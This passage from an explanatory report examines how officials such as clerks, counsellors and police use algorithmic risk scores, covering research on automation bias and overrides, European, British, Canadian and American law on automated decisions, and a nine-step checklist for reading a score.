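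Officials may also disagree with a result but decide that changing it isn't worth the trouble, as the Polish evidence strongly suggests. If a clerk thinks a profile is wrong but leaves it unchanged because she fears an argument with her manager, the person she is serving still gets the wrong help, even though she isn't misjudging the computer.

An official who enters the answers can also change the result without overriding it, as some American caseworkers did to obtain foster care payments. A Polish clerk who wanted the single mother to get her bookkeeping course could choose answers that led to profile II, and the records would show this as acceptance. How often this happened in Poland or Spain is unknown, but any such cases would make the true rate of disagreement higher than the official one.

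Frequent overrides would not prove good judgement either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges who saw the recommendations of one American pretrial tool followed them 70% of the time. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. But in a study of sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. Such departures could add unfairness that the tool did not have.

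### Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

Researchers can test for automation bias more directly by giving people advice that conflicts with other evidence. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which of several teachers should lose a contract. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust computers too much, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

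In the first experiment, with 605 participants, it did not. The second, with 904, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. This selective adherence was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

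The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. The researchers ran the experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public. The participants also knew that their answers were being studied, unlike a clerk working alone on a benefits file.

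These results are evidence against the idea that people defer to an algorithm just because it is an algorithm. They are weaker evidence about Polish job centres, because participants had no queue of people waiting and no manager who would ask them to justify departing from the advice. People might also rely too much on any official-looking advice, whether from a person or a machine, and comparing the two would not reveal this.

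Later studies with somewhat different designs support the Dutch finding that people favour advice they already agree with. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not increase their trust. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Participants followed the computer's advice about 55% of the time, whether the system was discriminatory or designed to be fair, and tended to accept suggestions that suited their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants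 said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the computer.

One recent experiment did find more deference to a computer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and asked them to correct it. When the score was too harsh, the error that remained after correction was 22% larger if the experts believed that an AI had produced the score than if they believed that a person had. When the score was too lenient, this belief made no clear difference. The finding suggests that teachers should take particular care with computed scores that count against a pupil. It is less useful to Spanish police officers, whose worst mistake is to accept a grade that is too low. Nobody has yet run an experiment of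 this kind with officers grading the danger to a victim.

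## What the law requires of officials and their agencies

Bristol, Allegheny County and New York defended their scores by saying that a trained person made the decision. This is a strong defence under European and British data protection law, whose strictest rules cover only decisions that no person really makes. The European Union's AI Act and Canada's rules for federal departments can apply even when an official makes the final decision. Most American schools and counties are subject to neither kind of rule.

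### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, behaviour or finances. Producing a dropout or fraud score for a person is profiling. Solely automated decisions with these effects are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A school or benefits office will usually need such a law.

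The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder for a public agency to argue that Article 22 does not apply because its caseworkers make the decisions. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

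The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in the woman's protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

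An agency therefore cannot rely on a policy that staff make the decisions if in practice they nearly always follow the score. Polish job centre clerks, who hardly ever changed a profile, look much like the banks. But the court set no percentage of cases above which this applies, and as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, its conclusion depended on a factual finding about lenders. An agency could claim that its staff had their own reasons for agreeing with most scores, which would be hard to disprove unless it had recorded their views before they saw the scores.

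The ruling fits best where one body calculates a score and another uses it, as the education department and schools did in Wisconsin. An agency that does both has the information a claimant needs, so the gap in legal protection that worried the judges is smaller. For the ruling to apply, the effect on the person must also be significant. A letter offering a pupil a mentor probably doesn't meet that test, but withholding a parent's childcare money surely does.

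If Article 22 applies, the authorising law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats the article as a prohibition, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person never objected. The GDPR's preamble adds that such a measure "should not concern a child". The preamble is not binding by itself, but it would make a fully automated decision about a pupil hard to defend.

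Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token check. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An Allegheny hotline worker who read a family's records and listened to the caller would meet this standard, but a Polish clerk who left a profile unchanged despite thinking it wrong probably would not.

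The rest of the GDPR applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Organisations need a lawful purpose and must treat people fairly. The Dutch regulator relied on these general rules when it condemned the use of nationality in the childcare benefits model. Article 35 also requires an impact assessment before an organisation begins systematic profiling that will inform significant decisions, even if staff make those decisions. Police work comes under a separate directive from 2016, which has its own version of Article 22, so the SCHUFA ruling does not directly govern the Spanish police's VioGén grades.

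### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before then. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

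An agency may now make significant decisions automatically in most cases if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity, which many child welfare tools would use directly or indirectly. The police have parallel rules for decisions with a significant adverse effect.

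These rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A caseworker who has little information besides a score will therefore find it harder to show that her involvement was meaningful.

The regulator, the ICO, has tried to make the test clearer in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March. The previous guidance remains available until the ICO finalises the new one. Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, reported that the consultation would close on 29 May and that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. The draft appears to be the latest version. The law firm Wiggin says the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, so an agency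 should not assume that only a formal refusal or sanction counts.

A commentary on recruitment from the legal directory Chambers adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Polish clerks and Spanish police officers had formal authority to change decisions but seldom used it. In the impact assessment for its draft, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is unsurprising because the Act leaves the term open.

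Under this test, a family loses the special right to contest an automated decision if the council proves that its social worker really made the decision, even if a wrong score influenced her. The family can still ask for its data and complain in the usual ways, but it has less legal protection than if the score alone had decided the case.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a British government policy rather than a statute, requires central government departments, and public bodies under them that deal with the public, to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions. It does not bind councils, police forces or schools, so Bristol could choose whether to publish a record of its exploitation scores.

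The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 binds police forces and councils. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The same duty applies to risk scores, although the case did not concern them. A police force or council would have trouble defending a score that nobody had properly tested for bias, even if an officer checked every result.

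### Which scores the AI Act covers

The AI Act is a 2024 EU regulation that applies in stages. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, and its *Annex III* lists most of the uses that count as high-risk. The table shows how this list and the Act's separate ban on some crime predictions apply to the kinds of scores that frontline officials receive.

| What the score is for | Position under the AI Act |
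|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Telling police how likely someone is to become a victim of crime | High-risk |
| Telling police how likely someone is to offend, using more than profiling | High-risk |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned since 2 February 2025 |
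| Deciding on school admission, evaluating learning outcomes or judging what level of education a pupil should get | High-risk |
| Predicting which pupils will drop out | Not named |
| Deciding which reports of child abuse social services should investigate | Not named |

VioGén's purpose is on the list because the system estimates whether a woman will become a victim of another crime. The purpose of Bristol's exploitation scores would also be on the list if an EU police force used them, but this would be less clear if only social workers did.

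Article 5's ban on predicting crime exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. An officer would not break the ban by using a tool to help assess a suspect whom witnesses had placed at the scene, but using a model to look for future burglars among people with no connection to any burglary could break it.

The list leaves odd gaps in child welfare. The European Union's *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that people need certain benefits and social services to take full part in society. A score used to decide which families get support might therefore count as high-risk. The wording fits less well when officials use a score to choose which families to investigate, though an investigation can be much harder on a family.

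Schools face a similar uncertainty with dropout labels. A label that only prompts a counsellor to call a pupil's parents is probably not high-risk. Using it to place the pupil on a lower academic track would come close to judging the level of education the pupil should get, which is a high-risk use. A school that put a tool that was not high-risk to a high-risk use could also take on the duties of the tool's supplier under Article 25. The Act covers only systems that infer their results, so a plain rule such as "more than 20 days absent" is probably outside it.

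The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that classification depends on what a system is for, so having an official review its scores does not take it off the Act's high-risk list. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people. A benefits office therefore could not claim the exemption for a personal risk score by arguing that the score only selected applications for staff to check, as the Dutch tax authority might have argued.

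The European Commission published the draft for consultation in May, so its details could change. The draft treats the list as exhaustive. To add dropout prediction as a new category, the Commission must formally amend the list and show that the legal conditions for doing so are met.

### The duties that will follow, and their dates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override a result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency would break this rule if the staff overseeing the system lacked either training or the authority to depart from a score.

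Article 26 also requires organisations to monitor the system and tell people when it helps make decisions about them, although special rules apply to the police. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must set out who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. If New York's child services agency had been in the EU and its hidden score had been on the high-risk list, the agency would have had to complete this assessment before launch.

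None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus's recitals attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

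Public bodies can have even longer to comply for tools they already use. If a system is in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards, the supplier and the agency have until 2 August 2030. This gives agencies a reason to introduce tools early and leave them unchanged. Correcting a serious fault could bring the deadline forward if the correction counted as a significant design change.

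Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Somebody who asked for an explanation today would probably be told that no system yet counts as high-risk, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

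The European Union's amendments help agencies that want to test for bias now. Under a new Article 4a, organisations that use AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. The conditions are strict, and the article does not require organisations to test.

### Staff knowledge after the Omnibus

Article 4 of the AI Act is the only training rule that already applies to ordinary users of AI in the EU. From February 2025 it required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who used AI had a "sufficient level" of knowledge. It applies to more than high-risk systems, so it can cover a dropout score that Annex III does not list as high-risk.

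The European Union weakened this requirement in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development" of their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider what staff already know, the setting they use the system in and the people they use it on. For a school, this should mean guidance about pupils and dropout rather than a general video about chatbots.

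According to the European Union, lawmakers made the change because stricter duties did not suit every organisation and were a particular burden on smaller firms. The new wording also applies to large public bodies such as national benefits agencies, for which this is a weak reason to relax the rule. An agency still breaches Article 4 if it gives staff a score and does nothing to help them understand it, but sending round a short guide may well be enough to comply, even if many staff never read it. The AI Act sets no specific fine for a breach, so any penalty depends on national law.

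### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal departments have had to follow a fuller set of rules since April 2019. According to the GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an introduction on a government wiki, the directive applies principles such as transparency and procedural fairness to automated systems. The directive is a government order to its own departments, not an act of parliament.

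The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers tools that assist an official, even when the official makes the final decision. A federal benefits office could not avoid the directive by arguing that a score only ranks cases for staff, as New York's agency has argued about its own model.

Before using a system, a department answers the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which turns the answers into one of four impact levels. The tool takes into account the effects on people's rights, health and finances, how long those effects last and whether the department can reverse them. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision and the department must build in specific points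 at which staff can intervene. A tool that helps staff choose which letters to answer first might be at a low level, while one that could leave someone without a benefit for years should be much higher.

Training is required at every impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists it among the baseline requirements, and the Government of Canada's 2021 text of the directive calls for "adequate employee training" in a system's design, function and implementation. This is more specific than the EU's Article 4 because employees must learn about the particular system they use.

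However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments filling in the questionnaire to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. Not knowing the answer to a question about risk could therefore give a department a lower impact level, and so fewer safeguards. The directive also covers only the federal government. Canada's provinces run schools and child protection, so the directive does not apply to the officials most like those in Wisconsin and Allegheny County.

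### American rules for federal agencies and local ones

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, classifies a federal agency's AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for such systems or stop using them, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The practices require agencies to test each system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

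This memorandum binds only federal agencies. A federal benefits clerk could cite it if her agency gave her a high-impact score without training, but a Wisconsin school counsellor or an Allegheny hotline worker could not. Federal grants can set their own conditions, as they do for the ten winners of the 2026 child welfare grants, but a county that pays for its own tool does not have to meet them.

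Some state laws also cover local bodies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids state agencies and parts of local government to give people a "social score" that leads to certain kinds of unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The ban could apply if officials penalised a family for behaviour unrelated to the service, but it would be very unlikely to cover a dropout label that leads to an offer of tutoring. Ohio required every public school district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026, but a district could comply with one mostly about pupils' use of chatbots.

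Older American law sometimes gives people more protection. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court ruling, officials have had to give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a chance to be heard before stopping their payments. An agency that stopped a family's welfare because of an unexplained fraud flag would face a serious legal challenge even without a law on algorithms. The ruling helps much less when a score leads only to a closer look at someone's file.

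### A red label and no training

A school counsellor may see a red dropout label beside a pupil's name without having been told what it means or what to do about it. What the law requires in that situation depends heavily on where she works.

| Place | What the law requires now | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| An EU country | An impact assessment if the label informs significant decisions; some support for her understanding of the tool | The school or education authority |
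| England | An impact assessment on the same basis; attention to possible discrimination; safeguards if a significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | The school or education authority |
| Canada | The federal directive does not apply; provincial law may | The province or school board |
| Wisconsin | No training under M-25-21; compliance with federal civil rights and pupil records law | The school, district or state department |

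In the EU, a teacher can ask her head teacher what the school has done to comply with Article 4 of the AI Act. A school that has done nothing is in breach. If the school also uses a pupil's risk label to help decide which level of education the pupil can enter, then from December 2027 it will need trained staff with the authority to overrule the label. If it is keeping an older, unchanged tool, this requirement applies from August 2030.

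In England no general law requires training in reading risk scores, but a lack of it could weaken a school's legal position. If a counsellor moves a pupil to a separate programme solely because a risk score labels the pupil red, and she does not know what red means, the school could hardly call her involvement meaningful. If the move also affects the pupil significantly, the school would owe the pupil the safeguards for automated decisions. Proper training would help the school show that her involvement was meaningful.

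The duties in the table fall on the organisation because it controls the data, buys the tool and sets the working hours. Data protection law places them on the "controller" and the AI Act places them on the "deployer", and here both would normally be the school or education authority. An untrained counsellor does not personally break Article 4, but she still has her ordinary duties, such as protecting children from harm and keeping their records confidential. In English law, an official who has discretion must use it, so a benefits clerk cannot treat a score as an order when the law leaves the decision to her.

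Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in schools that receive federal money. Wisconsin's model used race, but a claimant would probably need to show that officials intentionally treated the pupil worse because of race.

FERPA, the federal law on pupils' records, lets parents inspect the education records that a school keeps about their child and ask it to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. Those records would very probably include a stored risk score. The school must also respond to reasonable requests to explain a record, so somebody there has to be able to answer if a parent asks why the label is red, although FERPA does not require the school to train its counsellor.

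## How an official should check, interpret and act on a score

The law puts most duties on the organisation, but a counsellor who sees a red label on her screen still has to decide what to do about the pupil. She can follow these nine steps without statistical training.

1. Find out what the score predicts, over what period, whether a high number is good or bad, and when the tool calculated it.
2. Check that the record belongs to the right person and that its main entries are true.
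3. Turn the label into a count. Of 100 people flagged like this, how many have the outcome?
4. Write down an assessment of the case, before seeing the score if possible.
5. List what you know that the model does not, and do not count the same fact twice.
6. Talk to the person or family.
7. Fit the action to the evidence. A flag can prompt an offer of help, but a sanction or an intrusion needs grounds of its own. Signs of immediate danger outweigh a low score.
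8. Record the decision and the reasons for it.
9. If nobody can answer the questions in steps 1 to 3, treat the score only as a prompt to look at the case, and report the gap.

An official who can choose when to open the score should start with step 4. Most answers to steps 1 and 3 are the same for everyone with a given label, so one staff member can find them and share them with colleagues.

### What the label means

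Wisconsin's dropout scores rose as the risk fell, so a counsellor who read a score of 30 as low risk would have been wrong. The date of a score also mattered, because schools got preliminary scores at the start of each year and final ones once the previous year's data were complete, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction. In 2016–17 a pupil's colour could change because of a new state exam, which widened the margins of error on the preliminary scores and so gave more pupils a yellow label and fewer a red or green one.

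Models also go out of date. Recht (2025) notes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An official should therefore ask which years the developers' cases come from.

For step 2, she cannot check hundreds of entries, but she can check the three or four that would worry her most if true. She should compare them with a source outside the database, such as a paper register or the family's account. Allegheny's hotline workers could work around their tool's fault because they still had the original files. If two brothers have similar names, she should also check the date of birth.

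For step 3, the official needs a figure from the agency. RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation in which only about 18 of every 100 prisoners labelled high risk reoffended. Officials disagree with the tool 3.2% of the time, and it does not show them the 18% figure. These numbers don't prove that officials follow false alarms, because the 3.2% appears to cover all prisoners, including those whom everyone would call low risk. But an official who sees only the words "high risk" cannot tell that most people with that label will not reoffend.

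Counts are easier to understand than percentages, as research on doctors described by Munro has shown. Later experiments on computer advice have tested something slightly different. In one that Agudo and colleagues discuss, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then learned what a computer program had predicted and that it was right 68% of the time. Few changed their answers. Knowing the error rate may have made them cautious, but they had also already committed to an answer. They also could not have worked out from the overall accuracy how many high-risk labels were right.

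Showing officials the right figure may not be enough. The Douglas County teams had such a figure on their screens but never discussed it. Requiring an official to write "about 30 in 100 do not finish on time" in her notes would at least ensure that she reads the figure.

### Judging before looking

People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer advice in pathology, experts on average moved about halfway from their first estimate to the computer's. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

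Agudo and colleagues tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants were also shown an assessment they believed came from an AI. This assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants gave their judgement before seeing it and the rest afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or change the assessment.

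| Participants who were accurate | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement in both cases when the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Decision on whether to confirm or change the wrong assessment | 43% | 34% |

When the AI was wrong, people who judged first did much better on their own. Once they saw its assessment, most of their advantage disappeared, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment, but 67 settled for "medium", although the evidence pointed clearly against the AI's assessment. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again improved people's own judgements, but the benefit disappeared once they saw the wrong assessment.

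Experts may be more reluctant to revise a first judgment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who judged the X-rays before seeing the computer's findings agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This was a drawback because the computer was more accurate than they were. But judging first took no extra time, which matters to an official with a full caseload.

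Other results are mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that the effect of the order is not entirely clear. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, those who tried brain teasers alone before using ChatGPT did better than those who had it from the start. But an official predicting a child's future can't recognise the right answer the way someone solving a brain teaser can.

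The evidence supports having the official assess the person before seeing the score, mainly because this produces an independent opinion, but gives little reason to expect that she will then use the score well. She should therefore keep her first assessment in the file unchanged, even if she later changes her mind. If that assessment conflicts sharply with the score, Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person or a committee should examine the disagreement.

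In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested a version of this idea on more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. A person and a computer judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the computer's answer decided the case. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the computer's advice. When the computer was right and the first person initially disagreed, people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time, whereas the second person's judgement matched it 71% of the time.

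The method did worse when the computer was wrong. People who had disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the computer's answer only 47% of the time. The method did better overall because the computer was right in 77% of cases. Most red labels in Wisconsin were false alarms, so a majority vote could confirm many of them. A colleague can help more by asking which fact explains the disagreement and how to check it.

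### The case against trusting one's own judgement

Steps 4 and 5 assume that an official's judgement is worth adding to the score, but decades of research give reason to doubt that. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions by trained people with predictions from statistical rules, on questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. He assumed that both had the same information, and found that the rules were rarely worse than the people and often much better.

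Recht reports two later reviews that support him. In the first, of 136 predictions, statistical and other mechanical rules were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% and about equal to experts in 48%. Experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%. In the second, of 48 predictions, the statistical rule did better in 52% and the experts in 10%.

Some of the rules were very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, such as whether they had ever held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the count with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, who could answer "uncertain". The count was at least as accurate as either psychiatrist, both for the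 men they expected to succeed and for those they expected to fail.

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 pupils have identical records, and 30 of them will not finish school on time. A forecaster gives each pupil a probability of not finishing, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and what happens, counted as 1 if the pupil does not finish on time and 0 otherwise. (Statisticians call the average penalty the Brier score.) A rule that gives all 100 pupils a probability of 30% has an average penalty of

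0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

No other single figure for the whole group gives a lower penalty. Now suppose a counsellor is worried about 50 of the pupils, so she gives them a 60% risk of not finishing and the others 0%. If her worry is unrelated to who finishes, 15 pupils in each half will not finish, and her penalty rises to 0.30. But if her worry is based on real knowledge and all 30 are in the half she worries about, it falls to 0.12.

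She can therefore predict better than the score only if she knows something that separates pupils whose records look the same. Experience helps only if it gives her such knowledge, and feeling sure does not help. Meehl gives the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90% when predicting whether he will go this Friday.

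Meehl accepted that people could notice such facts, but he challenged others to count how often they are right when they say a case is different. According to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), rules have predicted better than experts even when the experts had facts that the rules did not use. The paper also criticizes this research for mostly comparing yes-or-no predictions and seldom testing whether experts' probabilities were accurate. Officials need accurate probabilities to decide how urgently to act.

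### When overrides help

The count that Meehl wanted has been done for people on probation or under similar supervision, and risk levels were less accurate after officials overrode them. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. It measures accuracy as the chance that a person who reoffended had a higher risk level than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among people whose level an official had changed, the figure was 0.67 before the change and 0.59 after it.

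When officials have overridden risk scores, they have mostly raised the risk level. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), a study of 259,571 people under American federal supervision, found that nearly all overrides raised the level and that overrides made predictions worse. In Ontario, officials changed the level in 15.4% of cases and raised it in 94.1% of those, and predictions were generally worse there too, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, a study of 3,646 people, found that raising a level had different results from lowering it, so an agency should count the two separately.

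The federal overrides moved many people convicted of sex offences into the highest categories. An officer may supervise such a person closely because another offence would be terrible, even if it is unlikely, but these figures are based on who reoffends, so they count this as a mistake. Closer supervision may also prevent some offences. Even so, the conviction was already in the file, so it is a poor example of a broken leg. An officer worried about how serious a new offence would be should write that down instead of raising the estimate of how likely it is.

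Having a person work with a computer does not reliably combine the strengths of both, either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, but the same researchers found this pattern in 2024 in studies of mostly older kinds of AI.

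The best evidence that officials' knowledge is useful comes from cases where they choose how to help rather than predict an outcome. Georgia State University took part in a randomised trial of closer advising that included an early warning system. Its students in the programme had better grades after four years and a higher graduation rate after six, although none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined what the university's five specially trained advisers did in 5,269 meetings with these students.

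The researchers tested whether an adviser's actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the students' records. If they were, the adviser may have known something that wasn't in the records. About two-thirds of the advisers' actions plausibly drew on such knowledge. In their notes, the advisers wrote about money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. The test cannot prove that the advisers chose well, and the researchers did not have the original risk scores. But the finding is consistent with the sensible departures from the score that workers made in Allegheny and in the Colorado trial.

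For step 5, an official can ask whether the fact would change the estimate of a colleague who had never met the family. "The mother's violent ex-partner got out of prison on Monday" passes this test. "I have a bad feeling about the mother" does not, though a vague worry like this can still be a reason to find out more.

She must also ask whether the score already includes the fact. If 25 days of absence helped to produce a red label, finding 25 days in the register only confirms that the input was right. Wisconsin's dashboard made it easy to count the same absences twice, because it showed an attendance rating beside the overall label and used the previous year's absences for both. Absences since September would be new evidence, because the model had not used them.

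### Talking, acting and keeping a record

In step 6, the official will learn most of what the model lacks. She should ask about a specific fact, such as the missed days, and let the person correct it. But if somebody in the home may be the source of the danger, calling that person could make things worse, so she should follow her agency's protection procedure on whom to speak to first.

For step 7, it helps to imagine that the tool did not exist and ask whether the other evidence would justify the action.

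| Action | What it needs besides the flag |
|---|---|
| Reading the file or checking this term's attendance | Nothing |
| Offering help that the person can refuse | A check of the main entries, and some idea of what would help |
| Questioning a family or demanding documents | A specific concern that the official can state |
| Stopping a payment, moving a pupil or seeking a child's removal | Evidence that would justify the action without a score, and the legal steps it requires |

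A low score is never a reason to ignore a sign of danger. The social worker in Snow's invented case knew about the child's bruises, and Spanish police knew about the knife in the cushion. Either fact was reason enough to act. An official who sees signs of immediate danger should skip the other steps and act at once.

The record in step 8 should include the score and its date, the count from step 3, the official's first assessment, any facts the model lacked, the action, and a review date. The official should also give a one-sentence explanation, whether she follows the score or departs from it. In Catalonia, a second person has to approve a change to a prisoner's risk level. Such a rule can catch bad overrides, but like Allegheny's rule on flagged cases, it makes following the tool easier than departing from it. Asking for an explanation in every case makes the difference in effort smaller.

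Step 9 matters because advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In one experiment (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026), people withheld judgement 30 percentage points less often when AI advice was available. The effect was about as large when more was at stake, and people's answers were less accurate with the advice than without it. An official who cannot find out what a score predicts or how often it is wrong should write "meaning of score unknown" in the file. She can still look at the case, but she should give the score no weight in the decision and tell her manager what is missing.

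### A 12-year-old with a red label

Leo, an invented pupil, is 12 and in seventh grade. His school uses a tool that works like Wisconsin's did. In mid-October his counsellor gets a list of pupils to review, without their scores. Leo moved to the school in February, is quiet and hands in his homework. In her state about 10 in 100 pupils do not graduate on time. Nothing she knows about Leo sets him apart, so she writes "about 10 in 100" in her notes.

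Then she opens the dashboard. Leo has a score of 72, with a margin of error of 3, and a red label for high risk. The score is the estimated chance, in per cent, that he will graduate on time, more than five years from now, and it uses data from last school year. His range of 69 to 75 is entirely below the threshold of 78.5. A score of 72 means that about 28 in 100 similar pupils did not finish on time, and the figure for all pupils with red labels is about 30. So around 70 in 100 pupils with Leo's label graduate on time anyway. (These rates come from pupils scored in eighth grade, so they are only a rough guide for him.)

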